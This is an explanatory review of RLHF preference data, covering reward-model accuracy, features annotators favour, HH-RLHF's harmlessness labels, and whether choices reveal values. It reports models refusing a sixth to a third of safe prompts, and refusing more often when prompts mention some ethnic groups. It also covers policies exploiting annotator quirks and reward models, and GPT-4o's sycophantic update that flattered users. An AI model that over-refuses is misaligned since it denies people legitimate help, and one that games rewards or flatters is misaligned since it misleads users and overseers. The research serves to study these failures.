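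The team trained four small policies with 13 reward models each and measured improvement with another reward model, whose scores it treated as the truth. It also devised versions of accuracy that ignore errors unlikely to do harm. These usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but no version had a correlation with improvement above 0.4, and some correlations were negative. The results were similar when a GPT model judged the policies.

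A reward model's accuracy can also change as the policy is trained. In a toy experiment in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the reward model ranked the initial policy's outputs well but became much less accurate as the policy's outputs shifted during training. The true reward rose at first and then fell. A test set of responses written before training can't reveal this loss of accuracy.

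People should therefore make the final judgment of a policy by looking at its responses, but the choice of people matters. Ziegler and colleagues warned in 2019 that it is "perilous" to evaluate a policy with the annotators who supplied its training labels. Their approval shows that the policy has learned what they reward, and training rewards it for exploiting quirks in how they judge. In the team's summarization experiments, the annotators preferred the policy's summaries to reference summaries written by people, but not to a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article.

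New judges help only if they can recognise a good answer. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which human evaluators rated a policy 9.4 points higher after RLHF, while a measure of its true performance fell by 1.8 points. When answers can be checked for correctness, a developer needs to check them as well as ask people whether they approve.

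## The features that annotators' choices favour

The third step from choices to values requires that annotators choose based on the quality the developers asked about. An annotator might pick the warm reply to the panicking user every week because it is longer. The preference would be stable, but the label would be evidence of a preference for length rather than helpfulness.

Labels don't record why annotators chose a response, so researchers look for features of responses that predict the labels across a whole dataset. Movva and colleagues call these features expressed preferences. If annotators usually choose responses with bulleted lists over responses without them, the dataset expresses a preference for lists, even if no annotator would give that as a reason.

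### Finding the features

Earlier studies mostly tested guesses, for example that people like long or polite responses. Movva and colleagues' method instead finds the features in the data.

1. Embed both responses. An embedding model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. Subtract one list from the other. Whatever the two responses have in common mostly cancels out, and the result represents how they differ.
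3. Learn a few sparse features. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder compresses each difference into 32 numbers and learns to rebuild the difference from them. Only about four of the 32 can be nonzero for a typical pair, which encourages the network to use each one for a single recognisable contrast. A positive number means that the first response has more of the feature, and a negative number that the second does.
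4. Describe each feature in words. A language model reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the two sets of judgments correlate. On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass.
5. Regress the choice on each feature, with length held constant.

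The first four stages ignore the labels, so they give a dataset's measurable preferences. The fifth fits the equation

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma w)$$

where $z_j$ is the pair's value on feature $j$ and $w$ is the difference in word count. The coefficient $\beta_j$ measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice between responses whose lengths differ by a given amount. Without $w$, a feature such as "uses headings" would get credit for the extra length that usually comes with headings.

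These few features predict choices fairly well. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their predictions averaged 0.67 across five datasets, compared with 0.77 for a reward model trained on the same choices. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over chance on Arena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. The features listed for HH-RLHF therefore leave out most of what makes its labels predictable. Movva and colleagues suggest that some of what is missing may depend on the prompt, as the correctness of an answer does.

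Some annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing, which provides a separate check on the features. In 60% of 5,000 cases, the explanation mentioned at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random. A mention counted even if the annotator disliked what the feature predicted they would like, so the result shows only that the features are often about the right subject.

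### What people chose in each dataset

The table gives some of the results. The third column shows the average change, in percentage points, in a response's predicted chance of being chosen when it has more of the feature than the other response. The last column shows how often the feature occurs.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change | Occurs in |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives advice without first asking a clarifying question | +7 | 24% |
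| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9 | 10% |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| Arena | Avoids sexual roleplay or descriptions | −14 | 9% |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
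| Community Alignment | Gives practical steps instead of advice about one's state of mind | +17 | 15% |
| Community Alignment | Stresses sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 | 18% |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 | 12% |

Annotators in all the datasets favoured direct, relevant answers and structured formatting, but most other preferences varied between datasets. Judging by the table, Reddit's voters would probably favour a reply that encourages the panicking user, while Community Alignment's annotators would favour one that suggests a quick run-through.

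Movva and colleagues used a language model to check for the same features in 10,000 comparisons from each dataset. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be chosen on Reddit and Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Arena's voters liked an informal tone, which PRISM's participants disliked more than any other feature in the comparison. Reddit's voters liked responses that took a critical stance and stressed negative consequences, but Community Alignment's annotators didn't. Many developers pool these datasets and so train their reward models on contradictory labels.

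Some of the contradictions come from the task rather than the people. HH-RLHF's harmlessness labels favour the safer response by design, while Arena asks visitors which answer they prefer. A visitor who wanted an explicit story and got a refusal can sincerely vote for the other answer. The vote fails the third step only when a developer treats it as a judgment of which answer is both safe and helpful.

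Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the strongest refusals and found that the refusal was usually justified, while the other response often contained unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the other response. A small reward model trained on Arena's votes then picked the right answer on only 8.9% of RewardBench 2's safety items, where random guessing would score 25%. After the team swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the 1,000 comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest, the retrained model scored 46.2%. Its other scores did not change noticeably.

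The same swap also changes Arena's ranking of chatbots, which depends on the votes. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. The swapped labels record what the researchers think voters should have chosen. Swapping labels may be a sensible way to make a model safer, but it makes the data worse evidence of what the voters wanted.

Movva and colleagues point out that all of these effects are correlations. Arena usually compares different models, and if the stronger models also use more headings, headings will predict votes even if voters don't care about them. A reward model can learn the correlation either way. To find out whether a feature itself changes people's choices, researchers have to vary it while keeping the rest of the response the same.

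### Length, formatting and confidence

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran an experiment of this kind. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. GPT-4o then rewrote the result to remove that feature, so that both versions in each pair were its rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, with ties allowed, and the majority judgement was used.

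Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that chosen responses in preference datasets tend to be longer than rejected ones and that RLHF makes models wordier. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a "consistent but modest" preference for longer responses and concluded that length alone could not separate chosen responses from rejected ones. Longer responses often contain more information, so this correlation doesn't show that people like length for its own sake.

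In the rewriting experiment, the extra length was padding, but automated judges, including reward models and general language models, preferred the padded version 60.1% of the time. The general language models' choices differed from people's most on length and vagueness. Across all five features, how strongly a response showed the exaggerated feature correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12 on average) and positively with a strong reward model's (+0.36). So in ordinary data, people probably prefer longer responses partly for their content, but a reward model can learn to favour length itself.

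People preferred the version with lists about as often as the reward models did, although both versions were meant to have the same content. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data, when only one response had lists, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe these as human choices, but the training data also includes material generated by language models, so the figures may not reflect people's choices alone.

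*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reported that human evaluators favour lists, bold text, links and emojis. It also found that a reward model can develop a strong formatting bias when less than 1% of its training data is biased.

A preference for lists doesn't necessarily fail the third step, because a list can be more helpful. One Community Alignment annotator, comparing plans for a bike tour, explained that the list made the route easier to follow. The preference becomes a problem if a reward model learns to apply it everywhere, including to a letter of condolence. Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators prefer paragraphs, and found that annotators varied more on this than on any other feature.

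The evidence that annotators favour confidence is less direct. Crowdworkers for HH-RLHF tended to reject responses that expressed uncertainty, although Anthropic had asked for honesty. Many of these responses were evasive or confused, so the crowdworkers may have been rejecting unhelpfulness rather than honest doubt. A reward model trained on their choices could still learn to penalise both. A 2024 study cited by Movva and colleagues found that training on HH-RLHF made models more overconfident. In PRISM, by contrast, asserting definite opinions lowered a response's chance of winning by 8 points. People seem to want definite advice on practical questions and more caution on contentious ones.

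Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that trying to correct a preference for length can lead to a preference for confidence. They trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning, using a Skywork reward model and prompts from UltraFeedback. In some runs they penalised the policy for every token it wrote. This shortened responses as intended, but the policy became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly, although its score on multiple-choice questions didn't change. In runs without the penalty, the policy's expressed confidence and accuracy didn't change from their starting levels.

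They attribute this to the reward model rewarding several superficial features at once. When the penalty reduces the reward for one feature, the policy earns its reward through another. Brevity may also explain part of the result, since a short answer leaves less room for qualifications. The experiment tested a trained policy, not people, so it doesn't show that annotators reward a confident tone.

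Bharadwaj and colleagues tried correcting the training data instead. They added comparisons in which the rejected response had an exaggerated feature, to train the reward model not to treat that feature as a reason to prefer a response. The model's average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but it rose slightly for lists and flattery, which the original model had favoured no more than people did. Lamparth and colleagues think researchers must also train a policy on the corrected reward and check whether other features have changed before calling such a correction a success. They found too little reported evidence to establish success for any of the 30 published corrections they surveyed.

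### What "harmless" meant in HH-RLHF

A label can be correct under the developers' instructions and still train a model to do the wrong thing. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the responses marked as chosen in HH-RLHF's harmlessness data. They read 400 conversations to develop categories, then sorted about 4,200 more, a random tenth of the total.

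| Category | Share | What the chosen response does |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Declines for safety reasons, or explains why the request is harmful |
| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Talks nonsense, misunderstands, repeats the question or asks for more information |
| Harmful | 43.7% | Answers the harmful request or expresses harmful opinions about minorities |

The researchers sorted each conversation only once, so the exact shares depend on their judgment. But acceptable responses would be the majority only if they had misjudged many cases. The harmful category exists because Anthropic's design labelled the response that crowdworkers hadn't picked as "chosen", even if it too explained how to commit a crime. In the unhelpful category, the chosen response was less harmful only because the model had failed to answer, so a reward model can predict these labels by favouring confused responses.

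The crowdworkers' prompts also varied in how dangerous they were, from questions about violent crimes to one asking what the model would write with alphabet soup. The dataset doesn't record how serious each prompt was.

To see what models learn from these data, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models without extensive safety training. They used direct preference optimization on the helpfulness data alone, the full dataset, or a version without prompts containing any of 50 identity words, such as "Muslim" or "young". They then measured how often each model refused safe and unsafe prompts.

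| Training data | GPT-2 Large: safe, unsafe | Pythia 2.8B: safe, unsafe | OPT 2.7B: safe, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.1%, 0.1% | 0.1%, 1.4% | 0.1%, 1.0% |
| Full dataset | 33.7%, 61.2% | 16.0%, 44.2% | 26.0%, 62.5% |
| Without identity words | 23.2%, 49.2% | 17.2%, 39.3% | 21.4%, 59.3% |

Training on the harmlessness data made all three models refuse many more unsafe prompts, but also between a sixth and a third of the safe ones. The team detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it counted some confused responses as refusals, such as apologies for not understanding the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's responses after training on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpfulness data.

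Refusals also depended on which group a prompt mentioned. The fully trained GPT-2 refused 92% of safe prompts about African Americans and 88% of those about Hispanic people, but 20% of those about older people and 30% of those about young people. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmlessness data, while "old" and "young" are more common in the helpfulness data, so the models may have learned to associate some groups with harm. Removing the prompts with identity words reduced these refusals for nearly every group. However, this also removed safety training and reduced refusals of unsafe prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the words.

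Half of 100 prominent papers that cite the dataset mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, often as an unavoidable result of making models safe. The audit suggests that some of the loss of helpfulness comes from the data, since refusing a harmless question because it mentions an ethnic group makes a model less helpful but no safer.

### Whether human feedback teaches flattery

Many researchers blame human feedback for sycophancy. An influential early paper, Anthropic's *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), found that sycophancy was common in five AI assistants of the time. Later papers cite it for the view that preference data reward responses that validate the user.

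The best-known case came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, changed how the model used memory and included fresher data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

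Before the launch, a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the users' verdict. This is good evidence that users can approve of a model despite a fault that experts notice. The evidence about the fault's cause is weaker, because several changes happened at once and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The explanation also concerns ratings of single responses by the people being flattered, whereas preference datasets mostly contain comparisons.

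In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect in the comparisons themselves. They kept 41,783 examples from HH-RLHF, Arena and Community Alignment in which the user had made a claim. A language model judged whether each claim was valid and rated each response on a seven-point scale from strongly challenging the claim to explicitly endorsing it. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last column excludes pairs in which both responses were equally agreeable.

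| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap in points | More agreeable, when unequal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 | 59% |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 | 52% |

People therefore favoured agreement only slightly, and often with good reason. When the user's factual claim was valid, the gap was over 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Arena. Someone who is right has reason to reject a response that contradicts them, and preferred responses were less likely to challenge a valid claim strongly, by 4.1 points on Arena. Preferred responses were also more likely to endorse a claim they should have challenged, but only by 2.0 points on Arena, 2.3 in HH-RLHF and 0.1 in Community Alignment.

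These small gaps understate what a reward model could learn, because it learns mainly from pairs whose responses differ on the feature. When only one response wrongly agreed with the user, people preferred it 55% of the time on Arena and 58% in HH-RLHF. This preference is weaker than the one for lists, but it is still in the wrong direction.

Arena's voters showed a much stronger preference when the user made an invalid moral claim, for example by insisting that it was right to humiliate a colleague. The gap was 23.4 points on Arena, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Arena's gap is one of the largest among many slices of the data, so chance is more likely to have inflated it. Each reported slice has more than 100 comparisons, so the margin of error is at most about 13 points either way. The true gap on Arena is probably smaller than 23 points but above zero.

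The judging model adds further uncertainty. Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other models as judges. All three judges found a positive overall gap in every dataset, but any two of them gave the same verdict on which response was more agreeable, if either, in only 54–61% of pairs. Random errors in these verdicts would make the measured gaps smaller than the true ones.

The differences between datasets may depend on whether annotators were judging responses to their own opinions. In HH-RLHF and Arena, the person choosing had written the prompt. In Community Alignment, most conversations opened with a prepared prompt. Strangers judged the pairs in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, and they preferred the flattering version only about half the time. The general language models in the same experiment preferred it 75–85% of the time, so replacing human labels with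 AI labels could make sycophancy worse. (Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.)

The Meta study contradicts the claim that human feedback teaches flattery because people generally reward it. Some groups of choices do favour unwarranted agreement, though, particularly where people judge replies to their own views, and training can amplify a slight preference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained models on the scores of an AI judge, rather than on the human labels. Half of the judge's instructions emphasised a value such as supportiveness, and the other half emphasised its opposite. After 10 training steps, the two sets of models differed by 0.3 percentage points in how often they wrongly agreed with users. After 1,000 steps, they differed by 3.0 points.

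Wrongful agreement may also come from sources other than preference data. Placing a short profile of the user before the question raised it by an average of 7 points across 14 models, without further training.

### Errors that annotators miss

An annotator can try to choose the more accurate response and still pick the wrong one, as Anthropic's crowdworkers may have done when they preferred answers with broken web addresses. Movva and colleagues' method can't detect this problem, because they removed questions with objectively correct answers. Embeddings are also unlikely to capture whether an answer is right.

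The Meta study contains weak evidence that annotators favour agreement even when the user is wrong. Community Alignment's annotators in the United States preferred agreeable responses by 10.1 points when the user's factual claim was false and by 3.4 points when it was true. Annotators who knew that the claim was false should have favoured the response that corrected it. Some may not have known, while others may have preferred a polite response to an accurate one. The 10.1-point figure comes from only 375 comparisons and has a margin of error of at least seven points.

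How much missed errors matter depends on how many annotators notice them. Suppose one response is wrong but neatly formatted as a list, and the other is correct but in plain paragraphs. A share $q$ of annotators notice the error and choose the correct response. The rest judge by appearance and pick the list with probability $s$. The share who choose the wrong answer is then

$$(1-q)\,s$$

Formatted responses won 65.5% of the time in Bharadwaj and colleagues' sample. If $s$ has that value, the wrong answer gets most of the labels unless at least 24% of annotators notice the error. If 10% notice, the wrong answer gets 59% of the labels, and a reward model that fits those labels will score it above the correct answer.

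To prevent this, the developer has to raise $q$, for example by giving annotators more time, letting them look things up or hiring people who know the subject.

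## Whether preferring a response shows a value

Annotators' choices may not show what they consider important, even if they notice every error and no unrelated reason affects which response they pick as more helpful. The fourth step in inferring values from choices is to assume that the choices do show this, for example that someone who prefers a compassionate reply values compassion.

Suppose a person asks a chatbot about a mole that has changed colour. One answer says that moles often change and that this one is probably nothing. The other says that most changes are harmless but that a doctor should look at it soon. The person picks the first answer. They also want to stay healthy, and they sincerely consider honesty one of their most important values.

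| Concept | Meaning | In this case | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | One act of picking | The reassuring answer | The label |
| Preference | A ranking of particular options | Reassurance above the warning, at least tonight | Similar choices on other occasions |
| Interest | What would make the person's life go better | Having a doctor look at the mole | Medical facts |
| Value | What the person holds important across situations | Honesty | What they endorse on reflection and act on elsewhere |

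Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish values from preferences in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*. They place goals between the two. A goal is what someone is trying to achieve in a given situation, such as getting to sleep tonight. Even an observer who knows the goal can't necessarily infer the value it serves.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between wanting something and wanting to want it. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction to separate values, which people endorse on reflection, from preferences they simply have. The person with the mole wants reassurance but may wish they were more willing to hear bad news.

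### From utility to reward models

The idea that a single number can represent what someone wants is much older than RLHF. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert traces it from the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which weighed outcomes by their probability, through Jeremy Bentham's scale of pleasures and pains to a theorem John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. They proved that if a person's preferences meet a few conditions, a utility function can represent them. For example, the person must be able to rank any two options, and someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Lambert thinks preferences in RLHF meet essentially none of the conditions.

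Many economists also inferred people's preferences from their choices, an approach called the theory of revealed preference. Its basic consistency rule, the weak axiom, is that someone who picks A when B is available should not pick B on another occasion when A is available.

RLHF inherits this approach with an allowance for mistakes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the usual assumption, called Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of a choice $c$ grows with its expected utility $U(c)$:

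$$P(c) \propto e^{\beta U(c)}$$

When $\beta$ is zero the person chooses at random, and as it grows they pick the best option more and more reliably. With only two responses, the formula becomes

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[U(y_1)-U(y_2)]\big)$$

which is the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta U$ as the score. If the assumption holds, a reward model estimates the annotator's utility.

The labels can't confirm the assumption. Reversing the signs of both $\beta$ and $U$ leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so someone trying to pick the worst response would produce the same data as someone with the opposite tastes trying to pick the best. Nobody thinks annotators behave this way, but we rule it out from what we know about people, not from their choices. The labels also can't rule out more plausible possibilities, such as an annotator who picks what they think the developer wants.

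The classic objection to inferring so much from choices comes from Amartya Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977). In the central passage, quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), Sen says that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to reflect the person's interests, represent their welfare, summarise their idea of what should be done and describe their actual choices. He called someone with no use for these distinctions "a bit of a fool". The person with the mole chose the reassuring answer, but the other answer served their interests better, so a single ordering cannot both describe their choice and reflect their interests.

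Sen also argued that people act on commitments, sometimes choosing what they expect will leave them worse off. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes a line in which personal welfare "may be just one" of the considerations in a choice. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* discusses Sen's example of a polite guest who leaves the last apple in a bowl but would take an apple if there were two. An observer who saw only the first choice might conclude that the guest dislikes apples, and one who saw both might call the guest inconsistent. An economist can make the choices consistent by treating "the last apple" and "one of two apples" as different options, but only after working out that the guest cares about manners.

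### How often papers treat preferences as values

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on value alignment to find out what their authors meant by values. It reports that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, and that 82% used preferences to represent them. Another 9% based values on principles. It also reports that 87% of the papers used some form of utility maximisation, and that 91% did not specify whose values they meant.

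The sample makes these figures higher than they would be for alignment research as a whole. Smart and colleagues started from four influential papers, three of them the RLHF papers by Christiano, Bai, Ouyang and their colleagues. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited these, then kept those that treated values as a central concern. A paper that builds on RLHF is likely to use preferences and maximise a reward. Hegemann and colleagues also caution that the result does not describe every approach, since some alignment researchers specify moral criteria or use an established list of values.

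Deciding whether a paper "defines or describes" values also takes judgment. Two people read each paper, and on average they agreed 75% of the time. Their agreement was only 0.22 after correcting for chance, although such scores tend to be low when most answers are the same. They agreed more often on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles (86%, or 0.47 after correction). The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but a large majority of these papers clearly moved from preferences to values without explaining why.

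### The case for using preferences

There is a serious argument for doing so, even if few of the papers make it. In its strongest form it goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers can observe people's choices but can't observe their values directly.
2. People are usually better placed than anyone else to judge what matters to them.
3. Anything a person cares about can influence a choice between two responses, including honesty and the welfare of strangers.
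4. Other ways of measuring values require someone to decide what counts as a value, and so risk imposing one theory of the good on people who reject it.
5. Preferences between responses are therefore the best available measure of what people value.

The third premise answers part of Sen's objection, because the mathematics of utility doesn't require people to be selfish. A utility function can give weight to leaving the last apple for someone else. The fourth premise is probably the main attraction for developers, because their users disagree about religion and politics, and a developer who trains on users' choices can at least say that the users made them.

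The two premises use "preference" in different senses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the word can refer to a disposition to choose something, to liking it more, or to a judgment that it is better all things considered. The first premise requires that researchers can observe preferences, and they can observe something close to the disposition. But the second premise is attractive because we owe respect to people's own judgment, and that respect applies mainly to what they think all things considered. The person with the mole is disposed to pick reassurance but might still judge, after a moment's thought, that the warning was the better answer.

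Someone who thinks that preferring a response shows a value can try to support that claim by asking people to choose under conditions in which they tend to pick what they judge best. The argument then depends on whether anyone can specify those conditions without already having a theory of what people value.

### Habit, pressure and changing tastes

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, think that nobody can infer values from observed preferences alone, because those preferences combine values with impulse, addiction, fashion and social pressure. (Tan Zhi-Xuan is a lead author of both critiques, so they are not independent.) Someone who puts their career before their relationships makes the same choices whether they are ambitious or giving in to other people's expectations. Similarly, a dataset doesn't show whether an annotator picked a list because it made the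 answer clearer or because they were used to seeing lists.

Defenders of preferences have proposed several fixes. Some economists exclude choices made under distorting conditions such as addiction. Others "launder" preferences by correcting them for biases and missing information. A third approach is to ask people about their meta-preferences, meaning the preferences they would like to have. For a preference dataset, these fixes could mean giving annotators more time, telling them the relevant facts before they choose, or asking which answer they would want a chatbot to give them if they were frightened.

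Edelman and colleagues reply that each repair relies on a judgment from outside the preferences. Someone has to decide how much information is enough and which conditions distort a choice. This seems right, but it is less damaging than they suggest. Giving less weight to a choice made in panic takes a value judgment, but one that people with very different values can accept. It is much less contentious than deciding whether tradition matters more than autonomy. Meta-preferences also leave much of the decision to the person concerned. So the objection shows that preferences can't be the whole measure, but carefully elicited preferences can still be part of it.

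Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly recommend modelling people as making good use of limited time and attention, and giving more weight to choices made after longer deliberation. The aim is to infer what people would choose if they were more thoughtful and better informed.

Repairs of this kind work less well when the chatbot has influenced the preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through interactions with AI systems. A system that satisfies expressed preferences may be respecting its users, or it may have taught them to want what it offers. If a chatbot always plays down symptoms and its users come to expect this, they will pick reassuring answers in the next round of data collection, and the developer will count each pick as evidence that the chatbot is doing well. Asking about meta-preferences may not help, because these can change too.

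A defender can fairly respond that all preferences have causes, and that they often change for the better. Someone who learns more about medicine, for example, may come to prefer frank answers. But we have to know why each preference changed before we can call this an improvement and the growing taste for reassurance a deterioration. Edelman and colleagues make the same point about the shift from accepting slavery to rejecting it, which a record of preferences would show as just another change in ranking.

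### Choices without reasons

Edelman and colleagues also object that preferences leave out reasons. If someone values honesty because it enables trust, a ranked list of options doesn't record that connection. The omission matters when a model has to act in a situation the data didn't cover. Hegemann and colleagues imagine a digital assistant that refuses a student's request for a thesis extension after a family emergency, because its user has refused such requests before. The assistant had learned only the user's earlier decisions, not the values behind them. The user had refused those requests for the sake of consistency, but would have put care for the student first this time.

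To make the reasons explicit, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by separate standards, which for the answers about the mole might be honesty, comfort and usefulness. The person then weighs these standards against one another as far as possible, and finally makes a decision, which is all that a label records.

Defenders can reply that enough choices will reveal the reasons indirectly. If someone picks the more honest answer whether it is kind or harsh, short or long, honesty is the best explanation. This works only if the data contain such variety. Suppose a reward model gives a response a score of $a$ points if it is honest and $b$ points if it is formal, and in every training comparison the honest response is also the formal one. The predicted chance of choosing it is

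$$\sigma(a+b)$$

so the labels determine only the sum. With $a=2$ and $b=0$, the model predicts that people choose the honest, formal response 88% of the time, and it predicts the same with $a=0$ and $b=2$. When a new comparison sets an honest, informal response against a dishonest, formal one, the formula becomes $\sigma(a-b)$. The first version of the model gives the honest response an 88% chance and the second gives it 12%.

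The Deep Value Benchmark tests whether language models predict a user's choices from the user's values or from the style of the options. Ashkinaze and colleagues showed each model between five and 40 choices by an imaginary user. In one combination, the user always preferred an AI agent that avoided harm and used formal language to one that promoted justice and used informal language. The model then had to predict whether the user would choose an agent that avoided harm but used informal language or one that promoted justice but used formal language. The score is the share of predictions that followed the value and not the style.

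The team built 400 combinations from 11 values, such as loyalty to promises and respect for tradition, and 20 surface features that people had rated as shallow. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta followed the value 30% of the time on average, and all nine scored below 50%. The larger version of a model usually did no better than the smaller one. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 25%, and telling them to follow the underlying value raised it only to 33%. Of the 11 values, the models followed respect for tradition most often, at 51%.

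The user's past choices fit both explanations equally well, so there was no correct answer for the models to find. This also explains why 40 examples helped no more than five. The score measures which explanation a model favours when the data fit both, and these models favoured the surface feature. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the value isn't always reasonable, since values don't always guide choices. They also checked that people could match the options to the values, but those people knew which value the user preferred or which values the options expressed, so the checks don't show how people would do on the test itself.

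The result is indirect evidence about RLHF, because the experiment prompted finished models and didn't train a reward model on the choices. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may generalise differently.

The models did well on a related task when the researchers told them which values the options expressed. This suggests that developers could benefit from recording annotators' reasons, which Community Alignment includes for some choices. Developers can also write comparisons in which the values a response expresses don't vary with its surface features. Edelman and colleagues point out that writing such comparisons requires some theory of values. To find out whether someone values integrity, a researcher has to ask about cases such as keeping a promise under pressure, and choosing those cases requires knowing what integrity is. Zhang and colleagues, for example, took the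 dimensions of their survey's prepared answers from political science.

### Looking for values in the text of a dataset

Researchers can also try to identify values from the text of the conversations instead of inferring them from choices. Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, reviewed philosophy and ethics journals and compiled seven groups of human values. They assigned 6,501 HH-RLHF examples to these groups by hand and trained a classifier on the results. They then used it to sort all of HH-RLHF and two other datasets, WebGPT Comparisons (answers to questions, from an OpenAI project) and Alpaca GPT-4 (instructions with responses by GPT-4). The table shows the two most common groups in HH-RLHF and the least common one.

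| Value | HH-RLHF, chosen | HH-RLHF, rejected | WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

Obi and colleagues conclude that these datasets favour supplying useful information over values such as justice and well-being, but their categories mostly describe a conversation's topic. They classified a question about where to get a flu vaccination under information seeking, and one about which branch of the military is largest under wisdom and knowledge. When a user asked how to buy a slave and the model replied "Are you sure you want to do that?", they classified the exchange under justice and rights.

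If the method measured what annotators preferred, the chosen and rejected columns should differ, but they are almost identical. This doesn't mean that annotators were indifferent to values, because the two responses in a pair usually have the same subject. The classifier also received at most 128 tokens, and the two records in a pair are identical up to the final response, so in longer conversations it may have received the same text for both. For WebGPT, Obi and colleagues used the first answer in each pair whether or not people had preferred it, so those figures contain no information about preferences.

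The method is still useful for finding which subjects a dataset covers. A person checked 500 of the classifier's decisions and found 84% correct. If 1.76% of HH-RLHF concerns justice or rights, that is about 3,000 comparisons. Obi and colleagues say such small shares make it "virtually impossible" to capture the full variety of preferences on these subjects. That seems too strong for 3,000 comparisons, but it is surely true of WebGPT, where the share is 0.04%, or about eight answers.

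### Goods that have no common scale

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone deciding whether to stay in a democratic country and face a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may be unable to say which option is better, and yet may not think they are equally good. Philosophers call such goods incommensurable because they can't be weighed on a common scale.

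A small improvement to one option can show how this differs from a tie. If the two options were equally good, a slightly higher salary in the second country should settle the matter, but many people would remain just as torn. A single score can't represent this, because if $r(A)=r(B)$, any improvement to $A$ raises its score above $r(B)$. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several alternatives, including utilities that are ranges instead of points. If $A$ is worth between 2 and 6 and $B$ between 3 and 5, neither is clearly better, and moving $A$'s range up by 0.1 doesn't change that.

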